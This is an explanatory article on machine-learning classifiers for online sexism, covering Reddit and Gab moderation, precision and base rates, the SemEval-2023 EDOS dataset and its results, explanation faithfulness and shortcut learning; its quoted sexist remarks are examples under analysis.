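# Automated detection of online sexism: classifiers, explanations, trust and the limits of automated moderation

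## What online sexism is and how classifiers are used to moderate it

Automated sexism detection is the use of machine-learning models to find posts, comments and messages that demean women because they are women. These models, called classifiers, take a piece of text and return a label ("sexist" or "not sexist") or a score, such as the probability that the text is sexist. Social media companies use classifiers against hate and harassment because their users write far more than any staff could read. Researchers build classifiers specifically for sexism, and many now want each label to come with an explanation because they expect moderators and users to distrust a label without one.

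### Sexism and misogyny

*SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexist content as any implicit or explicit abuse that targets women because of their gender, alone or combined with another trait, as in abuse of Black or Muslim women. It presents EDOS, a dataset of posts from the discussion site Reddit and the social network Gab. Other datasets define sexism differently, some more broadly.

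Misogyny is narrower than sexism and means open hatred of women, as in "I hate women." Someone who comments that men's and women's brains are simply wired differently may not hate anyone, but the comment ties women to a fixed stereotype, and Kirk and colleagues count it as sexist.

Psychologists also distinguish between hostile and benevolent sexism. Hostile sexism is openly negative. A mild example is the complaint that women's football is bad because the players are slow and clumsy. Benevolent sexism sounds kind but can still demean women. "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished", for example, implies that women are weak. A detector for misogyny alone would miss this sentence, though Kirk and colleagues hold that subtle forms of sexism can still do women substantial harm.

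Benevolent sexism is also hard for software to catch. The flower sentence has a warm tone and no slur or insult, and the prejudice lies entirely in what it implies. Many jokes and stereotypes work the same way. Researchers call this implicit sexism, meaning sexism without slurs or open hostility.

### From a score to a removal

Suppose a user posts the flower sentence on a platform that runs a sexism classifier, and the model gives it a score of 0.62. The platform must choose one or more thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. With invented settings, it might remove anything above 0.95 immediately, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a human moderator's queue, and leave the rest alone unless another user reports it. The flower post would go into the queue. Reddit described a similar arrangement in a report under a California transparency law for the last quarter of 2023, in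 which automated systems send suspect content to staff for review or remove it when confidence is high.

A moderator then reads the post and keeps or removes it. After a removal, the platform may notify the author, with or without giving a reason, and may add a penalty. Reddit usually starts with a warning, followed by a three-day suspension, a seven-day suspension, and then a permanent ban. If the author appeals, someone reviews the decision and can reverse it.

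Platforms often reverse moderation decisions that users appeal. According to the European Commission, users in the European Union have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own channels under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These decisions concerned content and accounts of every kind, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. On Reddit, users appealed 12,970 account penalties for hateful content in the last quarter of 2023 and won 2,075 of those appeals, or 16%. Neither figure is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people who appeal tend to think they have a case, and wrongful removals that nobody appeals aren't counted.

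Raising the threshold reduces false positives (acceptable posts that the system flags) but increases false negatives (sexist posts that it misses). Reddit lets its moderators make this trade-off in a harassment filter it introduced in 2024. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Now Use an AI Model To Fight Harassment*, the low setting "filters the least content but with the most accurate results", and a high setting is for communities that would rather catch more.

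### Measuring a classifier

Classifiers face a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged posts that are sexist, and recall, the share of sexist posts that the system flags. A classifier that flags only one blatantly sexist post has perfect precision but almost no recall, while one that flags every post has perfect recall but poor precision.

Accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of all posts that receive the right label. It is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. The EDOS test set, for example, has 4,000 posts, of which 970 are sexist. A program that labels every post "not sexist" gets the other 3,030 right, so it is 76% accurate even though it detects no sexist posts.

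Macro-F1 exposes the trick. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low. The do-nothing program has a precision of 3,030/4,000, or 0.76, and a recall of 1 for the class "not sexist", which gives an F1 of 0.86. It identifies no sexist posts, so its F1 for the class "sexist" is 0. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores with equal weight, however many posts each class contains, so the program scores 0.43. Kirk and colleagues report the same figure, 0.431, for their simplest baseline.

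Even a good macro-F1 on a test set can give a false picture of how a classifier would perform on a live platform, because sexist posts are much rarer there. Take a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags one acceptable post in twenty. Run it on 100,000 posts of which 1% are sexist. It catches 800 of the 1,000 sexist posts. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 acceptable ones, which is 4,950 posts. Only 800 of its 5,750 flags are right, a precision of 14%. The same classifier looks entirely different when the share of sexist posts changes:

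| Share of posts that are sexist | Sexist posts in 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 24% | 24,000 | 19,200 | 3,800 | 83% |

The bottom row matches the share of sexist posts in EDOS. Kirk and colleagues deliberately raised that share by searching in places and for words likely to turn up sexism, since a random sample would have had too few examples to train on. The upper rows are closer to ordinary traffic. The paper cites estimates that abuse of all kinds may make up as little as 0.1% or 1% of posts, and sexism is only part of that. To reach 83% precision at a base rate of 1%, with recall unchanged, the classifier would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.16%.

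Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. When 1% of posts are sexist, the classifier labels about 95% of posts correctly, while a program that never flags anything labels 99% correctly.

The acceptable posts in a dataset like EDOS are harder to classify than average, because many of them come from forums hostile to women or contain the same words as sexist posts. A classifier would therefore probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversation about cooking or football scores than its test results suggest. Measuring the difference would require testing on live traffic, which outsiders rarely get to do.

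Reddit's 2023 report gives rough figures on flagging in practice, though they cover hate in general rather than sexism alone. Excluding chat, automation alone flagged about 966,000 items as possible hate in the last quarter of that year, and Reddit removed about 86,000 items flagged this way, roughly 9%. This share doesn't measure precision, because volunteer moderators removed other flagged items themselves and the two counts use slightly different dates. The share of correct flags may well have been higher.

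### How Reddit and Gab moderate

Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits. Employees enforce a site-wide content policy, and volunteer moderators write and enforce further rules for each subreddit. The first rule of the site-wide policy bans promoting hate on the basis of identity, and it lists gender as a protected trait. The Future of Free Speech (2023) dates the ban on promoting hatred to 2020. One of Reddit's examples of a violation is a comment arguing that the rape of women should be legal. The flower sentence is much milder and does not obviously break the rule, so whether a remark like it stays up depends mostly on the subreddit and its volunteers.

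About 1.1 million items that users and systems flagged as possible hate on Reddit in late 2023 were later removed. Volunteer moderators, or the software they had configured, were the first to remove about 57% of them. Reddit's staff and its own automation removed about 34%, and the users who posted the items deleted the rest.

AutoModerator is software that moderators program with words, phrases and patterns to look for. MIT Technology Review describes how a discussion of Donald Trump's remark about grabbing a woman's genitals would trigger it, because the post contains the offensive words even though it is only discussing them. The poster then has to ask a moderator to reinstate the post. Keyword lists also miss sexism expressed in words too innocuous to list, such as "delicate", "flowers" or "cherished".

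Reddit has been adding filters built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, which can take account of a whole sentence and its context. Android Authority reported that Reddit trained an early one, the 2024 harassment filter, on moderators' actions and on content that its enforcement teams and tools had removed. A filter trained this way will tend to repeat past decisions, so if moderators have usually left benevolent sexism up, the filter probably will too.

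According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), Reddit strengthened its automated enforcement against hate and violence in all English text in July 2026, with less than five seconds between detection and action. The company said that users' exposure to harmful content had fallen by more than 40%. Speed matters, since in the 2023 figures hateful items that only automation had flagged drew about 69 views each, against about 3,300 for items that ordinary users had reported, although part of that gap arises because popular posts attract more reports. But exposure doesn't measure false positives, because a system that removed too much would also reduce it.

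The following month Reddit opened Rules Hub to newly created communities. It uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule that moderators wrote in plain language. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) explains that moderators choose whether the system sends a suspected violation to their queue, filters it or removes it automatically. They can also test a rule on old posts and read logs of why the system acted. Moderators in more than 700 communities had tried it. Reddit intends Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work, but not its other functions, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). According to ZURB's company blog, one moderator complained that Rules Hub could enforce only two of a community's eight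 rules, and a Reddit vice president conceded that it was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator.

Gab takes the opposite approach. It launched in 2016 as a "free speech" alternative to Twitter and Facebook, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as a site that explicitly aims to protect free speech, including far-right speech. In March 2025 the British regulator Ofcom wrote to Gab about new rules that require platforms to tackle illegal content. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *US platform Gab 'can expect enforcement'* that Gab's chief executive said the company would not comply. According to The Record, Gab's lawyers dismissed the request and said they would refer Ofcom's letter to the US trade representative and the Justice Department. A company that rejects a legal duty to tackle illegal content is unlikely to filter out lawful sexist remarks.

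There appears to be no public evidence that either company runs a classifier built for sexism. Reddit's report sorts its enforcement into categories such as hate and harassment, but has no category for sexism. A subreddit that wrote a rule against sexist remarks and switched on Rules Hub would have something close to a sexism classifier, but neither Android Authority nor The Next Web gives any error rate for the tool. Kirk and colleagues write that automated tools for finding sexist content are now widely used, but they don't name a platform that has one. They took the posts in their dataset from Reddit and Gab because sexism on those sites is plentiful and varied, which is not evidence that either site uses the resulting models.

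### Explanations and what they are for

A label such as "sexist", or a score of 0.62, does not include a reason. Researchers have tried several ways to add one, illustrated here with the flower sentence. A category explanation names the type of sexism or the rule the post broke, here "backhanded compliment", without pointing to anything in the text. A rationale is the set of words that a person marks as the reason for the label, perhaps "delicate flowers" and "need to be cherished". Developers can train a model to predict these marks. Feature attribution assigns each word a share of the classifier's score, so "delicate" might account for much of it and "who" for almost none. A free-text explanation is a sentence or two written by a language model, such as "The post praises women in terms that imply they are fragile."

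Kirk and colleagues give the usual reasons for explaining why a classifier flagged a post as sexist. Users who lose a post without explanation may become confused, angry and mistrustful, and they find it harder to challenge a mistake. Moderators may not trust or fully understand a bare label, which slows them down. Developers who see only "sexist" and "not sexist" cannot easily tell which kinds of sexism their model misses. The paper offers these benefits as its motivation but does not test them with moderators or users. Its experiments measured how well competing systems predicted labels.

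A platform should want moderators to rely on a classifier appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, rather than to trust it for trust's sake. Of 100 posts flagged by the classifier with 14% precision, 14 are sexist. A moderator who trusts the system completely also removes the 86 acceptable posts, while one who distrusts it completely leaves the 14 sexist posts up. An explanation that makes every flag look more convincing would raise trust and make the moderator's decisions worse. The Next Web mentions research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. At that rate, the moderator would remove at least 66 acceptable posts.

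An explanation can similarly be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the classifier gave the flower sentence a high score mainly because it contains the word "women", which appeared often in the sexist posts in the training data. The free-text explanation about fragility would be plausible, because it fairly describes what is wrong with the sentence, but not faithful. The same classifier might also flag "Women are voting in record numbers", and a language model could probably generate an objection to that sentence too.

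A plausible explanation may be enough for a user who wants to know which rule a post broke, if a person has checked the decision. If nobody has, the user may argue against a reason that played no part in the removal. Developers need faithful explanations. Most readers would find it absurd that a score came from the word "women", but that explanation would show the developer what to fix.

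## Sorting Reddit and Gab posts by type of sexism: the EDOS task

EDOS, short for Explainable Detection of Online Sexism, was a competition to build classifiers that flag sexist posts and identify the type of sexism. It ran from September 2022 to January 2023 as part of SemEval, a yearly series of contests in language processing. In a SemEval task, the organisers publish labelled examples, teams train models on them, and the organisers score each model on test posts whose labels they have withheld. Meta's AI division funded EDOS.

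Kirk and colleagues, who ran the task, required systems to explain why a post is sexist by picking the right type of sexism from a fixed list.

### Three levels of labels

The coarsest level has two labels, sexist and not sexist. Posts labelled not sexist can still be abusive, because the definition of sexism excludes racism, antisemitism and other abuse aimed mainly at groups other than women. The annotators (the people who labelled the posts) marked 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist posts as abuse of this kind. A platform would probably want to remove many of those under other rules.

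The middle level divides sexist posts into four categories. "Threats, plans to harm and incitement" covers posts that express an intent to seriously harm women or that encourage others to do so. "Derogation" covers open insults and demeaning claims. "Animosity" covers implicit or subtle sexism, including the benevolent kind. "Prejudiced discussion" covers posts that deny that women face discrimination or justify it, for example by casting men as the real victims.

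At the finest level there are eleven subtypes, which the paper calls vectors:

| Category | Subtype | What it covers | Training posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm | Stating an intent, willingness or wish to harm women | 56 |
| Threats | Incitement and encouragement of harm | Urging others to harm women, or justifying such harm to them | 254 |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks | Negative claims about women's abilities, looks, sexual behaviour, intellect or morals | 717 |
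| Derogation | Aggressive and emotive attacks | Strong hostility such as disgust or hatred, including through slurs | 673 |
| Derogation | Dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification | Comparing women to vermin, disease or refuse, or reducing them to sexual objects | 200 |
| Animosity | Casual use of gendered slurs, profanities and insults | Gendered insults used without meaning to attack women | 637 |
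| Animosity | Immutable gender differences and gender stereotypes | Claims that men and women differ by nature; most sexist jokes | 417 |
| Animosity | Backhanded gendered compliments | Apparent praise that belittles women | 64 |
| Animosity | Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | Patronising advice to women on things they know more about | 47 |
| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | Denying, playing down or justifying the mistreatment of particular women | 75 |
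| Prejudiced discussion | Supporting systemic discrimination against women as a group | Denying, playing down or justifying discrimination against women in general | 258 |

Kirk and colleagues drafted the scheme from seven earlier taxonomies of sexism and misogyny, then adjusted it to fit real posts. They chose not to sort posts by the speaker's motive, which is hard to judge from a single comment, or by the effect on the target, which varies from person to person. The labels still depend partly on motive, however. The same slur counts as animosity if the writer used it casually and as derogation if the writer meant to attack women, and a reader often can't tell which from a short post.

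The scheme also assumes that every sexist post fits exactly one subtype. Sorensen, Korre and colleagues (2023), in *JUAGE at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, describe a post that contrasts the love between male friends with the way women are supposedly fake and hate each other. The post makes a nasty generalisation about women, which suggests derogation, and claims that the sexes differ by nature, which suggests animosity. The official label is animosity, but their classifier and one of the human annotators labelled it derogation.

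### Choosing 20,000 posts

Kirk and colleagues needed far more sexist posts than a random sample would contain, so they began with two pools of a million posts each. They drew the Gab pool at random from 34 million public posts written between August 2016 and October 2018.

For Reddit, they compiled a list of 81 subreddits likely to contain sexism and kept the 24 that had at least 100,000 comments over the same period. These subreddits belonged to four communities:

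- incels, men who demean women because they can't find a sexual partner;
- Men Going Their Own Way, who believe that women and feminism have corrupted society;
- men's rights activists, who typically hold that society discriminates against men;
- pick-up artists, who swap techniques for seducing women, many of them deceitful.

The team took 250,000 comments from each community, so that the slang of one group wouldn't dominate.

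They then selected 10,000 posts from each pool in six ways:

- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword, such as a gendered slur;
- 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a topical word, such as "she" or "girl";
- 1,000 spread evenly across the toxicity scores of Perspective, a general toxicity scorer;
- 1,000 spread evenly across the scores of a sexism classifier that the team had trained on seven older datasets;
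- 1,000 on which Perspective and that classifier differed by at least 0.8;
- 5,000 that combined topical words with Perspective's other scores, such as its score for identity attacks.

The fifth method looks for posts on which Perspective and the sexism classifier disagree. A post with a low Perspective score and a high sexism score may well be sexist in polite language. The reverse pattern picks out posts that contain swearing but have nothing to do with women. Both kinds are useful for training a model to respond to sexism instead of swearing. Still, 7,000 of every 10,000 posts had to contain a word from a list. This is a loose filter because topical words such as "she" are so common, but fewer of the methods could select a sexist post that contained no listed word.

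The posts are also old, so a classifier trained on EDOS gets no examples of slang coined after 2018. *FiRC at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Hassan, Bouchekif and Aransa, 2023) lists the words most strongly associated with each subtype in the training data. "Foid", an incel word for a woman, is associated with dehumanising attacks, "stormy" (presumably from Stormy Daniels) with aggressive attacks, and "Weinstein" and "metoo" with support for the mistreatment of individual women. A classifier may therefore pick up names that people have since stopped arguing about.

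### One guideline, one right answer

Nineteen women labelled the posts over two months in spring 2022, with three labelling each post. All had labelled hate speech before and had passed a 200-post screening test that covered every subtype. Kirk and colleagues recruited only women to reduce implicit bias and to involve the people whom sexism targets. If the three annotators did not all agree on whether a post was sexist, an expert decided. For the category and subtype, an expert decided only when no label had a majority. The experts were two of the paper's authors and the two most experienced annotators.

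The annotators had to apply written guidelines, with definitions, examples and edge cases, even where they disagreed with them. This is called prescriptive annotation. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own opinion and treats disagreement as information. Descriptive annotation suits research on how views of hate speech vary, but a platform that has to enforce one policy on everyone needs prescriptive annotation, because a model trained on a mixture of private opinions won't apply any policy consistently.

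One study tested how much guidelines matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered whether they personally found each post hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

Average agreement was 94% with the full guidelines, 74% for personal opinion and 73% with the short definition. These percentages understate the difference, because most posts got the same answer and people would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.78 with the full guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinion and 0.15 with the short definition. Agreement therefore improved with the detailed guidelines but not with a definition alone.

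Annotators can apply a bad guideline consistently, so high agreement doesn't show that the guideline is right. Röttger and colleagues argue that the benefit of prescriptive annotation is that it puts a belief in writing, so others can read it and object. Kirk and colleagues accept that the belief behind their own guideline is open to dispute. Their annotators all lived in the UK, and of the 12 who answered a demographic survey, seven were British, ten were White and 11 were 30 or younger. The posts are all in English. They acknowledge that any classifier trained on this data will reflect the values of the researchers and annotators, and that people elsewhere may legitimately draw the line differently. They released each annotator's labels so that others could study such differences.

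Training made the labels much more accurate. Before the main work, Kirk and colleagues gave 200 posts with known answers to 176 untrained crowdworkers, had seven of them label each post, and took the majority vote. The crowd correctly labelled 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others, which means it called almost everything sexist. The majority vote of the 19 trained women was right on 96% of all the posts. On the subtypes of the 57 sexist posts, the trained women were right 72% of the time and the crowd 14%. These appear to be the same 200 posts used in the screening test, in which case the women had qualified by doing well on them and the comparison is biased in their favour. That bias probably explains little of such a large gap.

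Even trained annotators with detailed guidelines often disagreed about the subtype. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, examined the individual labels for the 970 sexist posts in the test set. The three annotators never all agreed on a backhanded compliment, and they gave three different answers for 15 of the 18 posts in that subtype. The easiest subtype was the casual use of slurs, but all three agreed on only a third of those posts. The figures for all eleven subtypes add up to full agreement on about 18% of the sexist posts and three different answers on about 35%.

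In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), annotators labelling videos also agreed less on the type of sexism (kappa = 0.34) than on whether a video was sexist (kappa = 0.58).

For about a third of the sexist test posts, the annotators split three ways on the subtype and an expert chose the official label. A classifier that chooses a different subtype for one of these posts disagrees with the expert, as some of the annotators did.

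### What the systems scored

These were the macro-F1 scores on the test set in 2023:

| | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Median team | 0.832 | 0.619 | 0.423 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 0.824 | 0.593 | 0.317 |
| Always choosing the commonest label | 0.431 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
| Number of teams | 84 | 69 | 63 |

Hassan and colleagues came second on the binary task with a score of 0.874. Their system caught 780 of the 970 sexist posts and wrongly flagged 179 of the 3,030 others, for a recall of 80% and a precision of 81%. If only 1% of posts were sexist, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12%.

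Sorensen and colleagues won the four-category task with a system that correctly classified 699 of the 970 sexist posts (72%). On the eleven subtypes, they came seventh with 588 correct and Hassan and colleagues came fourth with 592, both about 61%. Macro-F1 is lower than this because it gives a subtype with 14 test posts as much weight as one with 205, and the systems did badly on the rare subtypes. For example, Sorensen and colleagues' system identified 5 of the 18 backhanded compliments (such as the flower sentence) in the test set, and Hassan and colleagues' identified 8. On condescending explanations, the two systems identified 1 and 2 of the 14, respectively.

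The organisers also tested category and subtype classification only on posts officially labelled sexist, whereas a platform would first have to find those posts. If a system detects 80% of sexist posts and assigns the right subtype to 61%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, it will do both for only about 49%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because posts that are easy to detect may also be easy to sort, but it can't exceed 61%.

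Later systems have scored higher, but the gap between the levels remains. Khan and colleagues (2025) reached 0.882, 0.728 and 0.602, from the coarsest level to the finest. Alajmi and Pergola (2025) had language models debate the uncertain posts and reported further gains on the two coarser levels in *When in Doubt, Consult*.

### How the winning systems worked

About 90% of the teams used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Most chose models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which had already learned a good deal about English by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text. The teams then fine-tuned these models, adjusting them on the 14,000 labelled training posts until the models predicted the labels well. The leading teams also used three other techniques.

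One technique was further pre-training, in which teams had the model predict hidden words in unlabelled posts before they showed it any labels. The organisers supplied two million such posts from Reddit and Gab. The model learns how people on those sites write, and nobody has to read and label the posts. Further pre-training left the score of the organisers' own DeBERTa baseline at 0.824 on the binary task, but raised it from 0.479 to 0.593 on the four categories and from 0.152 to 0.317 on the eleven subtypes. Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues (2023), in *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, started from a larger model and got smaller gains. When they added older hate speech datasets to the two million posts, their score rose from 0.600 to 0.636 on the categories and from 0.462 to 0.491 on the subtypes, while the binary score barely changed.

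Another technique was multi-task learning, which trains one model on several related tasks at once, such as detecting hate speech and sorting misogyny into another dataset's categories. The tasks share most of the network, so what the model learns from one can help with another. This is attractive when a subtype has only 47 training examples. Chernyshev and colleagues found that it helped with the categories, made little difference to the binary task and did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the subtypes.

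Their results also show why small differences on the leaderboard should be treated with caution. They chose their entry for the category task by its scores on other posts, and it scored 0.628 on the test set. A version they had not submitted would have scored 0.658. The top three teams on the binary task were less than 0.001 apart, so their order means very little.

Most of the top teams also used ensembles, which combine the answers of several models so that their mistakes partly cancel out. Hassan and colleagues divided the training data into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time. They did this with two sizes of DeBERTa and averaged the probabilities from all 20 models. A single model scored 0.861 on the binary task, and the ensemble scored 0.874. Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth (2023), in *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, gained less from a simpler ensemble,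 a majority vote of three models, which raised their score on the development posts from 0.835 to 0.841. They finished 34th of 84.

Sorensen and colleagues won the category task with a different method. They used a version of Google's language model PaLM with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). They left these unchanged and trained a prefix of five artificial "words", about 41,000 numbers in all, to put in front of each post so that PaLM would output the right category. They then combined the predictions of six versions by voting. After the deadline, they tried the method on the binary task without voting and scored 0.884, which would have won.

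None of these techniques explains a model's decisions. Averaging 20 models makes decisions harder to explain because there are 20 computations to trace.

### Posts that every top system got wrong

The ten best systems on the binary task misjudged the same 162 of the 4,000 test posts. Of these, 100 (61.7%) were sexist posts they missed and 62 were non-sexist posts they wrongly flagged. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with an earlier SemEval task on hate against immigrants and women, in which 89% of the top three systems' errors were false positives. They attribute the difference to the subtler sexism in their dataset. The contrast is weaker for individual systems such as Hassan and colleagues', which had almost as many misses as false positives.

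Of the 100 posts that all ten systems missed, 41 were animosity, 34 derogation, 16 prejudiced discussion and 9 threats. Kirk and colleagues say that they expected this, because animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit. But the categories differ greatly in size. The missed posts made up 17% of the prejudiced discussion, 12% of the animosity, 10% of the threats and 7% of the derogation. By this measure, threats were harder to detect than derogation, and prejudiced discussion was the hardest, perhaps because an argument that discrimination is justified can sound like any other political argument.

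Two of the authors, both women, read 100 of the 162 posts. They judged that the systems got 76 of the 100 wrong, missing 52 sexist posts and wrongly flagging 24 others.

Many of the missed posts were jokes or compliments. One commenter said that science and engineering can't be hard, since even women can do them. Another joked about buying a "smart" car that wouldn't start with his wife in the driver's seat. The systems also missed slang, irony and rarer insults such as "hag" and "witch". More surprisingly, they failed to flag a post whose writer asked how one learns to choke a woman and then discussed the technique. Kirk and colleagues suggest that phrasing it as a question may have helped disguise it.

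The systems wrongly flagged some counterspeech, meaning posts that object to sexism. In one, the writer complained angrily that women can't even be neutral and must always put on a show to entertain men and keep them from attacking. A platform that removed this post would silence someone for describing the problem its classifier was meant to address. The systems also wrongly flagged a matter-of-fact explanation of what Men Going Their Own Way believe, and criticism of individual women. One such post tells of a woman who left her friends for an unsuitable man, and ends with the remark that women can be dumb. The authors count it as not sexist, but many readers would call it sexist, as the classifiers did.

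The authors judged the remaining 24 posts to be labelling errors, which the systems had classified correctly. In 17 of these, the annotators had labelled a sexist post acceptable, typically one that presented a stereotype as speculation. In the other seven, they had labelled an acceptable post sexist, for example a plain insult to one woman that had nothing to do with her gender. So 17 of the systems' 41 apparent false positives among the 100 posts were correct. The labelling error rate across the whole dataset is surely much lower than 24%, because these were posts where all ten systems had disagreed with the label.

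Nine of the 24 were ambiguous and could have been labelled either way with more context. The annotators saw each post without its thread or any information about the author. If a man calls one woman stupid, he may be angry at something she did or may be using her to make a point about women, and the surrounding conversation would often show which.

The systems could misclassify posts with high confidence. Khan and colleagues found that a DeBERTa model gave most of its wrong answers on the training data a probability above 0.9. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would not send them these posts.

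Systems tended to confuse types of sexism that the taxonomy separates poorly. In the subtype task, Sorensen and colleagues' system labelled 57 of the 182 posts with casual slurs as aggressive attacks, which differ only in the writer's intent. It labelled 46 of the 119 posts with gender stereotypes as descriptive attacks, which are also stereotypes but openly negative ones. Class size may also have contributed, since models tend to favour labels that are common in their training data. Kirk and colleagues kept the imbalance because some types of sexism are rarer than others, but they concede that this makes it hard to tell whether errors come from unclear categories or from class size.

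### What a type label explains

Kirk and colleagues justify the word "explainable" by saying that the levels together show whether a post is sexist and why. "Backhanded compliment" fairly describes what is wrong with the flower sentence and is more informative to the user than "sexist". But the label does not show why the classifier flagged the post. A single word, such as "delicate", may have triggered it.

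In some systems the label cannot give the reason for the decision. Sorensen and colleagues used models based on BERT, an older language model, to decide whether a post was sexist, and PaLM to choose the category. A platform that combined them would be explaining BERT's decision with the output of a model that had no part in it, so the explanation might be plausible but could not be faithful. Hassan and colleagues' design is better in this respect because each model assigns probabilities to twelve outcomes at once (the eleven subtypes and "not sexist"). The subtype and the decision therefore come from the same calculation, although the reasons behind that calculation remain hidden.

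A classifier trained only to sort sexist posts by type also cannot label a post as not sexist. It would assign one of the types even to the angry complaint about having to entertain men. The post would then be wrongly removed, and the writer would be given a specific-sounding reason.

Even a wrong type label gives the writer of a post something specific to dispute. Someone whose complaint about harassment is labelled a threat of harm can point to the mismatch, which is harder to do with a score. Type labels clearly help developers, who could not otherwise have found that the best systems miss prejudiced discussion more than twice as often as derogation. Other researchers have since run experiments on whether the labels also help moderators. Sorensen and colleagues, who won the category task, warn that using the leaderboard to judge whether a system is fit to assist moderators would require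 extensive outside checks, which they had not done.

Kirk and colleagues mention other ways to explain a decision, such as predicting which words in a post justify its label, but leave them to future work. The EDOS labels offer little help with this. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), prescriptive annotation usually loses the link between a post and the guidelines used to label it. EDOS keeps part of this link because each subtype has its own definition, but it does not record which edge case or clarifying note settled a difficult post, or which words the annotator had in mind. A model trained on these labels therefore has no examples to learn from when identifying them.

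## Whether classifiers recognise sexism or only its vocabulary

The EDOS test posts came from the same forums and years as the training posts, so a classifier could score well partly by learning which words tend to appear in sexist posts on those forums. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that the model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but isn't what makes it right. A test set can't expose a shortcut that also works on its own posts, so several teams have written sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

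### A definition from psychological scales

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, noted that earlier datasets each covered a different part of sexism and seldom tied their labels to a theory. Psychologists have long measured sexist attitudes with scales, which are questionnaires that ask people whether they agree with a set of statements. The team collected 941 statements from 29 scales published between 1936 and 2015. After they removed duplicates and statements that were too specific, such as those about a single country, 764 remained, of which 536 were sexist and 228 expressed the opposite view.

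From the 91 sexist statements in seven of the scales, they derived four categories of sexist content:

- behavioural expectations, such as the rule that a woman shouldn't seem smarter than the man she is dating;
- stereotypes and comparisons, such as the claim that men are better leaders;
- endorsement of inequality, such as the view that employers should prefer men for many jobs;
- denial of inequality and rejection of feminism, such as the claim that women who ask for equality really want special favours.

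Their codebook treats phrasing separately. A gendered insult makes a message sexist even if the message states no opinion about women.

This definition is wider than the one in EDOS because it also covers rules about how men should behave. Its last category is open to dispute because people can reject feminism for many reasons. When crowdworkers sorted the 91 statements, their majority choice usually matched the researchers' for the first two categories but only about half the time for the other two.

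### Relabelling old tweets

Samory and colleagues then applied the codebook to samples from existing Twitter datasets and to new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They deleted that phrase before labelling because a pilot study showed that it primed people to see sexism in what followed. Five crowdworkers labelled each message, which counted as sexist if at least three judged it so. The last column shows other crowdworkers' edits, which are explained below.

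| Source | Messages labelled | Sexist under the codebook | Edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets previously labelled benevolent sexism | 678 | 183 | 396 |
| Tweets previously labelled hostile sexism | 678 | 278 | 567 |
| Tweets previously labelled not sexist | 678 | 8 | 21 |
| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 1,280 | 773 | 1,134 |
| Statements from scales | 764 | 536 | 129 |

Only 34% of the tweets that earlier researchers had labelled sexist were sexist under the codebook. Many of the others were abusive without being sexist, such as one wishing that a woman on television would be hit by a bus. Samory and colleagues call these tweets mislabelled. But part of the drop may come from the change in definition, or from an option that let crowdworkers say they couldn't judge a tweet without its context.

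A program reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on the old labels just by calling a message sexist if it contained a gendered word and not sexist otherwise.

### Editing out the sexism

Next, crowdworkers changed sexist messages as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. They produced 2,247 edited versions of 1,303 messages. Other workers checked the results, and the team discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

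One of the examples in the workers' instructions was "women are usually not as smart as men", which becomes harmless if "tall" replaces "smart". The simplest classifier in the study, a logistic regression, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts at −1.5 and gives "women" a weight of 2.0, "men" 0.8, "not" 0.5, "smart" −0.1 and every other word 0. The two totals are:

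- "smart": −1.5 + 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.7, a probability of 0.85
- "tall": −1.5 + 2.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.8, a probability of 0.86

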